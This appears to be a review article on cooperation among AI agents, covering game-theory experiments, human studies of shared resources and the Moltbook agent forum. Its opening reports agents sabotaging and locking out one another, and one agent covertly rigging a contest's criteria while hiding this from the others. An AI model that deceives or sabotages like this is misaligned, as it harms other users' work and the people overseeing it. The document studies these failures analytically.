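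All the models Anthropic tested soon assumed the others were deliberately obstructing them. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out and disguised their own software to protect it. Each act of defence looked like an attack to the other two agents, so the conflict escalated. The loop started from a misunderstanding, as no agent had instructions to harm another.

How the conflict ended depended on the model. Each model had 120 runs of up to four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent locking out the others or without a settlement. Agents reached a truce once they recognised that the others were following different instructions. They then removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked a human to decide.

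The 98% truce rate doesn't measure how much damage the agents did before reaching a truce. Mythos-class models often locked out the other agents before undoing this and negotiating. A more capable model can do more harm in that time, so the truce rate alone doesn't show that it is safe to give such agents control of a system people depend on. Warning agents that others may be working on the same program might prevent the initial misunderstanding, but the agents in Anthropic's test started without such a warning.

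A truce also doesn't guarantee a fair result. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest in which the fastest version of the program would win. In one of them, the agent working in the language Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself in its reasoning not to let the others notice. The losing agents accepted the result and gave up the task their own users had assigned them.

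## Experiments: mechanisms that make AI agents cooperate

Sellers that match each other's prices cooperate because undercutting is not profitable. Researchers have tried to give agents the same kind of reason to cooperate where cooperation would benefit everyone, by changing either how the agents are trained or the rules under which they interact.

### Learning to defect and learning to cooperate

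AI agents had trouble cooperating before language models existed. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, so that it more often takes actions that earn rewards. In 1996, small neural networks that learned the repeated prisoner's dilemma this way tended to end up always defecting. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studied agents that gathered fruit or hunted in packs in simulated worlds, where cooperating took a series of actions rather than a single choice. Each agent learned only from its own reward, and competition over shared resources led to conflict.

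An ordinary learner treats the other agents as a fixed part of its surroundings, even though they are also learning and its behaviour changes theirs. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues developed LOLA, a method in which an agent calculates how its actions will affect what its partner learns. Agents trained with LOLA learned tit-for-tat. However, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues point out in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) that the computation required grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes LOLA impractical for language models.

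Piche and colleagues found that language models need such a method even though they start with some knowledge of human norms. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, several open models became greedy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in two games about dividing items. Each agent learned to increase its own reward, without being instructed to be greedy. Agents trained this way could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, which was too cooperative to protect itself.

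Their remedy, Advantage Alignment, adds a term to the training rule. If an agent has recently done better than expected, training also strengthens its actions that help its partner. If it has done worse, training weakens them, so the agent learns to be generous to partners that treat it well. Agents trained this way cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation, even by an agent that was learning to beat them. But the method requires access to both agents' rewards during training, which competing companies might not want to share.

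In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each learner played half of its games against another learner and half against a randomly picked fixed strategy, and had to work out from its partner's moves which it was facing. These learners came to cooperate. Learners ended up defecting if they met only other learners or if they received their partner's identity at the start.

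Extortion is part of the explanation. It works on any partner that adapts to maximise its own payoff. Varied partners force a learner to adapt during the game, which makes it vulnerable to extortion. When Weis and colleagues froze such a learner and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it. When they then trained two extortioners against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more. The pattern held across ten training runs, but the experiments used a two-player game and small networks, so it may not carry over to language models in larger groups.

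### Early societies of language models

Other researchers tested language models without training them further. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) put five copies of a model in a simulation called GovSim, where they fished the same lake for 12 months. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and any fish left at the end of a month double, up to that limit. Five agents can therefore take 10 tons each every month indefinitely. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses. The agents chose their catches privately, then saw what everyone had taken and discussed it. Two other versions used a pasture and a polluted river instead of a lake.

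Most of the 15 models ruined the resource within the first two months. The best, GPT-4o, preserved it for the full year in 8 of 15 runs. That fell to 5 of 15 when a newcomer seeking only its own profit joined four established agents, though the difference could be due to chance. Letting agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. Prompting them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did also helped the resource last longer.

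*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied reputation over ten generations of agents. In each generation, 12 agents played 12 rounds of a game in which one agent can give up some of its points so that its partner receives twice as many. No two agents met twice, but donors could see how a recipient had recently behaved. The six agents with the most points then survived into the next generation, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

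Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned much more than those of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which earned more than those of GPT-4o. Claude's strategies against free riders became more intricate over time, while GPT-4o's agents became less trusting. Letting agents punish others at a cost to themselves helped only Claude. Selection may not explain these trends, because, as *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes, the experiment's design cannot rule out a bias in how models write new strategies. If a model made every strategy a little kinder when rewriting it, its agents would become more cooperative without any selection.

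Later work shows that cooperation depends much more on the rules of the game than on which model is playing, whereas these earlier studies made it look like a trait of particular models.

### Four mechanisms compared

Tewolde and colleagues tested repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts on the same models and games. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, which counted as two. One game was the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the first section. The others were:

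- **Public goods:** Each of three players has 1 point to keep or contribute. Contributions grow by half and all three share them equally, so contributing a point returns only half a point to the contributor.
- **Traveller's dilemma:** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that many points. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets 2 points more than that number, and the other gets 2 points less than it. Each therefore wants to go just below the other, which leads both down to 2.
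- **Trust game:** One player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if neither does.

The instructions told the models to maximise their own points and did not name the games. Every combination of models played each game three times, except under reputation, where partners changed every round. Under repetition or reputation, there was an 80% chance of another round, and agents saw the last three rounds. Under mediation or contracts, each agent proposed a mediator or contract, all agents voted, and the winning proposal applied.

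In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which users gradually moved to the models that earned more.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
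| Reputation, including how partners' past partners had behaved | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. With a mechanism, they mostly justified their decisions by citing their own payoff or what the other players would rationally do. They therefore didn't need goodwill to cooperate, but they would probably stop cooperating if the mechanism stopped working.

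Repetition was much less effective in the public goods game than in the prisoner's dilemma. One likely reason is that an agent with two partners cannot punish one of them by defecting without also hurting the other. But a contract can reward or charge each agent separately. In 94% of the contracts the models proposed for this game, contributing was at least as good for an agent as not contributing, whatever the others did. Since the agents voted on the proposals, one good contract was often enough for the whole group.

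Contracts benefited some agents more than others, because they can move points from one agent to another. On the same scale, Gemini without reasoning averaged 114% under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated without payments, while Claude averaged 56%. In the public goods game, Claude earned 0.85 points on average, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had defected. The margin of error is wide, so a few lopsided contracts may account for this loss. Even so, a group can earn a high total while one agent, and therefore its user, ends up worse off.

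### Why reputation did worst

In theory, reputation can sustain cooperation as well as the other three mechanisms can, but in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, the models other than Gemini defected in 50% to 100% of first rounds, when no agent had a record yet. Partners who saw that an agent had just defected then defected against it 80% to 100% of the time.

In a simple model, retaliation spreads when partners change. One agent in six always defects. The others cooperate in the first round, then copy their current partner's move from the previous round. If the pairs stay fixed, only agents paired with a defector retaliate, so 31% of all moves are defections from the second round on. If partners change every round, an agent that retaliates looks like a defector to its next partner, who then retaliates too. Defections make up 31% of moves in the second round, 60% in the fifth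 and 84% in the tenth. Reputation can therefore create a feedback loop that amplifies the defections of a few agents.

The fuller record should help break this loop, because it shows whom an agent defected against. It didn't help in the experiment, though the gap between 23% and 32% is within the margin of error. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't use a long history well. A good record also brought little reward, since agents cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Nor did a higher chance of another round increase cooperation, as theory predicts it should. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler record, the models achieved 54% of the possible gain when that chance was 70%, but only 32% when it was 90%.

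Reputation can work much better when it spreads through messages between agents. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had agents play a donation game with no fixed end in which no pair met twice. Without shared information, six of the eight models never cooperated. When each recipient could send everyone a message about the donor, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism, cooperation rose to between 60% and 100%, depending on the model.

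The messages may have helped because they carried a judgement as well as a fact. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with a 1 or a 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents were told what the two signals meant, and several models did worse even then. But comparing the two studies doesn't show that messages are better than records, because the studies differ in other ways. Zhu and colleagues' agents had more reason to care about the future, and each population apparently ran on a single model, which makes it easier to agree on a norm.

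Gossip can also be false. Zhu and colleagues added two attackers that always defected, praised each other and criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, because they compared the gossip with their own experience. This defence requires agents to have enough first-hand experience to check the gossip against. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites theoretical work in which even well-designed reputation rules became unstable once agents' private, noisy observations diverged.

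### When users switch to higher earners

Tewolde and colleagues used replicator dynamics to simulate users switching to models that earn more. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, users abandoned GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, and everyone's payoff fell. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the same switching raised cooperation to nearly 100%.

The mediator described earlier for the prisoner's dilemma, which cooperates only if both agents delegate, shows why the direction changes. If a share x of the population delegates and the rest defect, a delegator earns 1 + x on average and a defector earns 1. The share of delegators then changes at the rate

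dx/dt = x²(1 − x),

which is never negative, whereas the share of cooperators without a mediator always falls. But growth is slow while delegators are rare. Their share takes 3.1 units of time to rise from 50% to 90%, and 10.2 to rise from 10% to 50%. Selection can therefore strengthen cooperation that already exists much more easily than it can start it.

Selection also reveals which agents do well only by taking advantage of others. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen had the second-highest payoff when all six models were equally common, but fell to the second-lowest as the population changed.

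The near-perfect scores are narrower evidence than they may seem, because the simulation could choose only among six existing models and much of the improvement came from removing those that had failed to use the mechanisms. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes recognised that delegating was best but still chose at random to remain unpredictable. No developer entered an agent designed to exploit the others. Reputation has no score after selection because the way the experiment mixed partners did not allow the calculation, so its 23% and 32% are not comparable with the other mechanisms' final scores.

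### Large anonymous groups

Willis and colleagues found that imitation of higher earners made large groups more selfish. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies in words and then turn them into code. Half the instructions asked for a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic", and half for a selfish one. Each model wrote 512 collective and 512 selfish strategies for each of three games: the common-pool game described earlier, a public goods game, and a collective-risk game in which everyone gains if at least half the group contributes.

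Running code takes much less compute than asking a model for every move, so the researchers could test groups of up to 256 agents. In the common-pool game, groups that used only collective strategies from Claude or GPT did well at every size. Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four but reached only half of the possible range of welfare in groups of 64. Developers can run this kind of test before releasing a model, but a test with only four agents would have missed Gemini's problem.

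The researchers then simulated 512 users who copied the model and attitude of peers with higher payoffs. Users occasionally switched at random, so selfish strategies could return after disappearing. The table shows the averages at the end of 100 runs for groups of 4 and 64. Welfare ranges from 0% for the lowest possible group total to 100% for the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective strategies, groups of 4 | Collective strategies, groups of 64 |
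|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common-pool resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The 23% score for collective risk is slightly below the 24% that a group would score if everyone defected. A group scores lowest in that game when it falls one contributor short, because its members contribute and get nothing in return.

Each group here also played 20 rounds together, so repetition alone does not guarantee cooperation. Group size partly explains why the results differ from those of Tewolde and colleagues, whose games had two or three players. The public goods game of Willis and colleagues doubles all contributions and splits them equally among the group. An agent that contributes 1 point gets back 0.5 in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so it loses nearly twice as much in the larger group.

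Small groups also differ more from each other, which allows the comparisons between groups described earlier to favour restraint. If half the users choose collective strategies, about one in 16 groups of four will have only collective strategies. A group of 64 practically never will, so selfish agents in groups that large almost always have someone to exploit.

The agents were anonymous and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so they could not reward or punish any particular agent. They also had no way to make binding promises.

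An enforceable contract might solve the problem even in a large group. Suppose every contributor collects a fee from each of the other members. In a group of 64, a fee of 0.016 points would make contributing worthwhile, because 63 such fees add up to more than the 0.97 points a member loses by contributing. In a group of 4, the fee would have to exceed 0.167 points. If everyone contributed, the fees would cancel out. But someone would have to know who had contributed, so contributions could not be anonymous, as they were in this experiment. Neither study tested contracts in large groups, so it is unclear whether the models would agree on one.

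### Contributions that ignore the risk

An agent may cooperate out of habit rather than because a mechanism makes it worthwhile. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a different collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group's total falls short of 120, everyone loses their remaining units with a known probability p. Contributing an equal share of the target, 20 units, leaves each player with 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average. Reaching the target is therefore worthwhile only if p is above 50%.

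The table shows how many units an agent contributed on average when playing with copies of itself.

| Model | Risk of 10% or 90% | No risk | No risk, own cash as the stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 37.4 | 36.7 |

Four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk and their contributions could not help anyone. Four also contributed about the same at low and high risk. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. Three of the models could usually identify which choice paid more at a given risk, but this hardly affected how much they contributed.

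The instructions help explain why the models in Huynh and colleagues' study gave so freely while those in Tewolde and colleagues' study defected. Tewolde and colleagues told agents to maximise their own points. Huynh and colleagues' standard instructions said that the group "must" reach the target and stated no goal for the individual player. When the instructions said that only the agent's own cash mattered, most models almost stopped contributing at zero risk. Success in such a game is therefore weak evidence that an agent will cooperate under different instructions.

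A fixed habit can also fail when the agents differ. Six Gemini agents reached the target every time by each contributing exactly their share. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, usually because Qwen contributed nothing in the last round. Groups of Claude or Grok agents could absorb such a shortfall because they contributed more than necessary. Contributing extra therefore makes a group more reliable, but Grok's groups contributed so much that they lost 80% of the best achievable payoff.

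Which model imitation favoured in this game depended on the size of the population, although groups always had six members. At any risk below 100%, the player who contributes least earns the most in its group, whether or not the group succeeds. So when the population was a single group of six, imitation favoured Qwen, the lowest contributor. Under this selection, groups reached the target 47% of the time at 90% risk, compared with 76% if the model had been chosen at random. In a population of 30 with random groups, imitation favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, because agents could also copy members of more successful groups.

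This is compatible with Willis and colleagues' findings. Larger groups weaken the link between an agent's contribution and its own payoff, while a larger population divided into small groups lets users compare one group with another. Designers should therefore prefer many small groups to one large one. But small groups do not guarantee that a fair contributor will win, because Gemini's success depended on which other models were available.

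### What the mechanisms need in practice

In these experiments, the simulation supplied the conditions each mechanism requires. Outside a simulation, someone has to provide them.

| Mechanism | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Repetition | Partners that recognise each other, a memory of past rounds and no known last round |
| Reputation | A stable identity and a record that others can read and trust |
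| Mediation | A third party that agents trust to follow published rules and that can act for them |
| Contracts | Proof of who did what, something of value to transfer and a way to enforce payment |

Stable identity may be the hardest of these requirements for a reputation system to meet, because operators can easily start a new copy of an agent under a new name. The agents in the study by Tewolde and colleagues treated partners without a record better than partners that had just defected, so a defector would gain by changing its name. A system could tie each agent to a verified owner, or limit what newcomers can do until they have built up a record, though such limits would also burden honest newcomers.

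Repetition works even when agents have only a short memory. In the prisoner's dilemma, it worked about equally well whether they saw the last two, three or four rounds. But an agent that begins each task with an empty conversation remembers no past rounds unless its operator stores a record of them. The operator must also match that record to the right partner.

The mediators in the experiment were simple rules that software carried out exactly. A company acting as mediator could favour some clients or make mistakes, which would affect every agent that had delegated to it. Published rules help only if agents can check that the mediator follows them.

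Contracts may have done best partly because the simulation enforced them perfectly and at no cost. Outside a simulation, the agents' owners would have to accept the resulting debts, and someone would have to settle disputes about whether an agent had fulfilled its contract. Whoever runs the system would also have to be able to refuse contracts that harm outsiders, such as price-fixing deals.

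## Evidence from human groups

Economists and sociologists tested many of these mechanisms on people before anyone could test them on language models. Their participants usually played for real money, and some field studies cover groups that have shared a fishery or an irrigation system for many years.

### Cascades and converging estimates

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the model of information cascades into a guessing game. Participants took turns guessing which of two urns the experimenters were drawing balls from. Each participant saw one ball privately, knew all the earlier guesses, and earned money for a correct guess. In most rounds where the earlier guesses outweighed the evidence of a single ball, participants followed those guesses, forming a cascade.

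Hung and Plott (*Information Cascades*, 2001) repeated the experiment and also found substantial cascades in a version that rewarded people for agreeing with each other. That reward gave people a reason to follow the crowd even when they thought it was wrong. A grader that scores AI agents on how well they agree with each other would create the same incentive.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, to estimate six quantities, such as the number of murders recorded in Switzerland in 2006. The students estimated each quantity five times and earned more for more accurate estimates. Depending on the question, they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates or nothing between rounds. Seeing other people's estimates sharply reduced the differences between participants' estimates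 but hardly changed the error of the group's combined estimate.

A simple identity explains how this can happen. The squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the group's diversity, which is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. In this invented example, the truth is 100:

| | Estimates | Group's average | Group's error | Members' average error | Diversity |
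|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70, 110, 150 | 110 | 100 | 1,167 | 1,067 |
| After | 105, 110, 115 | 110 | 100 | 117 | 17 |

No member loses accuracy by moving towards the others, and two gain a lot, so each has a good reason to move. But the group's average is no better than before, and the truth now lies outside the range of estimates. Someone who asked these three for advice would wrongly conclude that the answer was almost certainly above 100.

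In the experiment, too, the estimates shifted so that the truth lay closer to the edge of their range. Lorenz and colleagues counted the estimates on each side of the truth and took the smaller number, which is at most 6 in a group of 12. This number was about 1 lower when participants saw other people's estimates. Those participants also gained more confidence than those who saw no one else's estimates, although their group had hardly become more accurate.

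The group's error even fell slightly, but probably because of the questions asked. A few enormous guesses inflated the averages that participants saw. When asked how many assaults were recorded in Switzerland, most people first guessed below the true number, 9,272, but the average guess was 135,051, so seeing it pulled people in the right direction. If most people had guessed too high, the same feedback could have made the group less accurate. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model, in which social influence helps or harms depending on how diverse and accurate the group is at the start.

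### Reinforcement from several neighbours

In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) tested whether a behaviour spreads better through clusters or through long-distance links. He recruited 1,528 people from health websites and gave each of them six or eight anonymous "health buddies". When someone registered for a new health forum, that person's buddies received an email inviting them to join. In half of the 12 networks, people's buddies were often buddies with each other. In the other half, Centola rearranged the links at random without changing how many buddies each person had.

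The behaviour reached 54% of people on average in the clustered networks and 38% in the random ones, and it spread more than four times as fast in the clustered ones. People were significantly more likely to register after a second invitation than after the first, and a third raised the chance again, but by less. Because Centola assigned people to networks at random, this is strong evidence that the layout caused the difference. The difference is in the same direction as in Banerjee and Moghaddas's networks of language models. But joining a free forum takes little effort and breaks no rule, so the result may not apply to behaviour that people have a reason to resist.

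### Talk and fines

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) asked whether people can protect a shared resource by making agreements, by fining each other or by doing both. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom summarises these experiments and later ones in the same series in a handbook chapter, *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (2002). In the experiments she describes, eight people each received tokens every round and could invest them in the shared resource or in an alternative with a fixed return.

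If the group invests X tokens in the resource, its gain over the fixed return is proportional to X × (72 − X), which peaks at 36 tokens, or 4.5 per person. The gain is divided in proportion to the tokens each person invests. If the other seven invest 8 tokens each, someone who invests x tokens receives a gain proportional to x × (16 − x), which is highest when x is also 8. Selfish players should therefore invest 64 tokens in total, which yields 39% of the maximum gain.

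With 25 tokens each and no communication, groups did even worse, achieving 21% of the possible gain. They would have gained as much by investing 68 tokens every round. The table shows their results under other rules.

| Rules | Share of possible gain | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No communication, no fines | 21% | – |
| One discussion | 55% | – |
| Discussion before every round | 73% | – |
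| Fines imposed by the experimenters, no discussion | 37% | 9% |
| Fines imposed by the experimenters, one discussion | 85% | 67% |
| Fines that the group discussed and voted for | 93% | 90% |

The agreements people reached in discussion were not binding, so a purely selfish player would have ignored them, but when groups could talk before every round, only 13% of decisions broke the agreement. Discussion does more than help people find the best plan. In another study Ostrom describes, the experimenter told participants the best joint strategy, and their behaviour changed for only one round. Discussion also lets people make promises, see that most others keep them, and scold the group when somebody does not.

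The temptation to defect still matters. When participants had only 10 tokens, repeated discussion brought them to 99% of the possible gain. This may be because they had less to gain by defecting. Under the payoff formula, if everyone else invests 4.5 tokens, a defector with 25 tokens can multiply its gain by 2.5 by investing 20, while a defector with 10 tokens can multiply it by at most 1.9. Limiting how much any one user can take may therefore help an agreement last, even if the limit is well above a fair share.

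Fines without discussion left groups worse off than no fines, because people spent so much on them. The 90% in the last row probably overstates the benefit of fines, since it covers only groups that chose to have them, and those groups may have been more cooperative anyway. A fairer comparison is between groups that had one discussion. Imposed fines raised their result from 55% to 67%, still below the 73% that groups achieved by talking before every round. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports a later experiment in which agreements raised cooperation but punishment did not, with or without an agreement.

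### Punishment that hits cooperators

Ostrom reports in her Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, that when people could pay to fine others, most fines went to those who had overused the resource. A few seemed to come from people who had been fined themselves and were taking revenge on those who had shown restraint.

In 2002, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed that people punish others even when they cannot benefit from it later. Their participants played a public goods game in groups of four that changed every round, so no two people met twice. Each participant had 20 units, and each unit contributed gave every member of the group 0.4 units. After contributing, participants could spend units to take away three times as many from another member. Most did so at least once, mainly against people who had contributed little, and contributions rose.

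Such punishment deters free riding only if free riders lose more from it than contributors do. Someone who contributes nothing instead of all 20 units saves 20 × 0.6 = 12 units. If the other three members each spend 2 units on punishing this, the free rider loses 18 units and ends up 6 units worse off than if they had contributed. But if the same person would have lost 9 units to revenge for contributing, free riding leaves them 3 units better off.

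In a 2008 study, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game in 16 cities, keeping the groups together for ten rounds. In some cities, including Athens and Muscat, participants often punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. In others, such as Boston and Copenhagen, this was rare. The option to punish raised contributions less where such punishment was more common. The same punishment rules can therefore reduce selfishness in one group and fail to do so in another.

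### Rules that lasted

Ostrom also compared real groups that shared fisheries, irrigation systems and forests. She first looked for specific rules that successful groups had in common, but the rules varied too much. Her team found 27 kinds of rules about who may use a resource and 112 about what users may do, and the ones associated with success differed from place to place. In 1990 she proposed eight broader design principles. The left column below lists them as updated in her lecture, and the right column gives a possible meaning of each for AI agents that share a computer system.

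| Design principle | Possible equivalent for AI agents |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users and the resource | A list of permitted agents with verified owners, and a stated capacity |
| Rules that fit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits | Quotas that match the system's capacity, and higher fees for heavier use |
| Most people affected can help change the rules | A vote for each owner, however many agents that owner runs |
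| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Logs of requests and remaining capacity that owners can inspect |
| Penalties that start low and rise with repeated violations | A slower connection at first, and exclusion later |
| Quick, cheap and local ways to settle disputes | A person or service that can decide within minutes |
| Government recognition of users' right to make rules | A platform operator that respects the owners' rules |
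| Several layers of organisation for large resources | Rules for each team within rules for the whole company |

The field evidence concerns only the left column. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) analysed 91 studies and found the principles well supported. Ostrom, describing an earlier version of the review, reported that two thirds of the studies confirmed that lasting systems followed most of the principles and failed ones did not. Some researchers who disagreed thought that successful groups were more flexible than the principles suggest.

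These studies are weaker evidence of causation than the experiments. In Nepal, irrigation systems run by farmers were generally in better repair and produced more rice than those run by the government, and a database of 229 systems showed the same pattern. The original analysis accounted for environmental differences, but nobody had randomly assigned the systems to farmers or officials, and farmers may organise more readily where they already trust each other.

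Ostrom's team found no group that used grim trigger, the strategy used in the proofs that repetition and reputation can sustain cooperation. Real groups punish a first violation lightly, which allows for mistakes.

### What carries over to AI agents

Information cascades and spread by reinforcement do not depend on any specifically human trait, so both can also occur among AI agents. Anthropic notes that in the tests where each group member knew different facts, its agents failed in the same way as people, who tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

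The benefits of many opinions are less likely to carry over to AI agents. The Zurich students' guesses were useful together because their errors were widely scattered, but copies of one model are often wrong in the same way. If any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging the estimates of n agents is only as accurate as averaging those of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | 12 agents are worth | 1,000 agents are worth |
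|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Keeping agents apart until they have answered would address the problem that Lorenz and colleagues found, but it does little for copies that would have agreed anyway. When Anthropic asked such copies to write short stories on any subject, several of them, in more than one run, chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When it asked a group to build something impressive, over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could have warned each other. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different models.

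Similarity can also make cooperation break down more abruptly. In Ostrom's experiments, some people broke agreements while most kept them, so groups lost part of the gain. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where Anthropic's agents could talk, they all settled on one strategy and then all defected at once. Identical agents might just as easily all keep an agreement, but when one decides to defect, there is no majority that still keeps it.

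The large effect of discussion on people depends on their willingness to keep promises that nobody enforces. Whether AI agents share that willingness seems to depend on their instructions. Talking reduced overuse in the fishing simulation of Piatti and colleagues, but most of the models that Tewolde and colleagues told to maximise their own points defected almost every time unless a mechanism made it in their interest to cooperate. People seem to be more consistent across settings. In a study of Brazilian fishers that Ostrom describes, those who contributed more in an experimental game also used nets with larger holes, which let young fish escape. An AI agent's behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than a person's of how it will behave at work, because a different user may give it different instructions.

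Fines and graduated penalties, like reputations, require a lasting identity. In Ostrom's laboratory, a fine reduced the earnings of a particular person, who stayed in the group and remembered it. If an AI agent's first violation brings only a warning, its owner can avoid heavier penalties by replacing it with a fresh copy after each violation. Copying also undermines votes on rules, since an owner with 20 agents could outvote 19 owners with one agent each. Penalties and votes therefore have to be assigned to owners rather than agents.

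Anthropic argues that human institutions such as courts and peer review work by changing incentives so that people expose and correct misplaced trust, without making people better judges of truth. Language models have learned about these institutions from text, but Anthropic found that its models did not reliably act on that knowledge without prompting. It did not report running the same tests on people, so it has not measured how large the difference between people and models is.

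Software can check everything agents do, which makes rules easier to enforce on them than on people. In a field experiment in Colombia, some villages discussed how much to harvest from a forest, while others had to obey a limit set from outside. Villagers under the imposed limit harvested more. Their chance of being inspected was 1 in 16 per round, which is realistic for a poor rural area. At that rate, a fine has to be more than 16 times the gain from breaking the rule to deter someone who cares only about money. If a system checks every request, the fine only has to exceed the gain. Such checks work for violations that software can recognise, such as exceeding a quota, but not for a misleading message that looks like an honest one.

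## Observation: a forum for AI agents and pricing software in real markets

The experiments described so far put agents or people in situations researchers designed. The largest public record of AI agents interacting outside an experiment comes from Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents only, which opened in late January 2026. An older record comes from markets where software sets the prices customers pay. In both cases, researchers can observe behavior on a large scale but have to infer its causes.

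### How Moltbook works

An agent posts in a topic-based community called a submolt. Other agents can vote the post up or down, comment on it and reply to each other's comments. The feed can rank posts by votes, and agents can subscribe to submolts and follow one another. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) point out in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* that Reddit works the same way, except that its users are people.

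The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that an owner installs on a computer. The owner describes the agent's personality in a file and adds Moltbook's instructions. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Form Without Function* that the agent then regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook and follows it by looking at the feed, perhaps commenting, and perhaps writing a post. An agent's behaviour on the forum therefore depends on instructions from both its owner and the site.

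*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports over 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February, but registrations are a poor measure of activity. By 6 October, De Marzo and colleagues had found only 184,909 agents that had ever posted or commented. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the first 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each.

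Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 and brought the founders into its AI research division, according to Reuters' *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026). By then the initial rush was over. Weekly active agents had peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90%. In early October, the forum still received roughly 10,000 posts and tens of thousands of comments a day, but only a few dozen new agents.

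### Votes and replies

*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,040 posts from the forum's first twelve days. Inequality between accounts, measured by the Gini coefficient (0 if all accounts have the same amount, close to 1 if one has everything), was 0.601 for posts written and 0.992 for upvotes received. The median account was active for only two and a half minutes, so part of this inequality is between accounts that stayed and accounts that left almost immediately.

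Early accounts collected more upvotes than later ones. They had more time to collect them, and their popularity may also have attracted further votes. On a human website, researchers added upvotes at random and found that a single one made further upvotes 32% more likely. We can't tell from Moltbook's vote counts whether its agents copy each other in this way.

Agents rarely downvote. Downvotes made up 0.31% of the 13.5 million votes that De Marzo and colleagues analysed, compared with a typical 10% to 20% on Reddit. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3% of comments had no upvotes. A reader, human or AI, therefore learns little from the votes about whether a comment is right.

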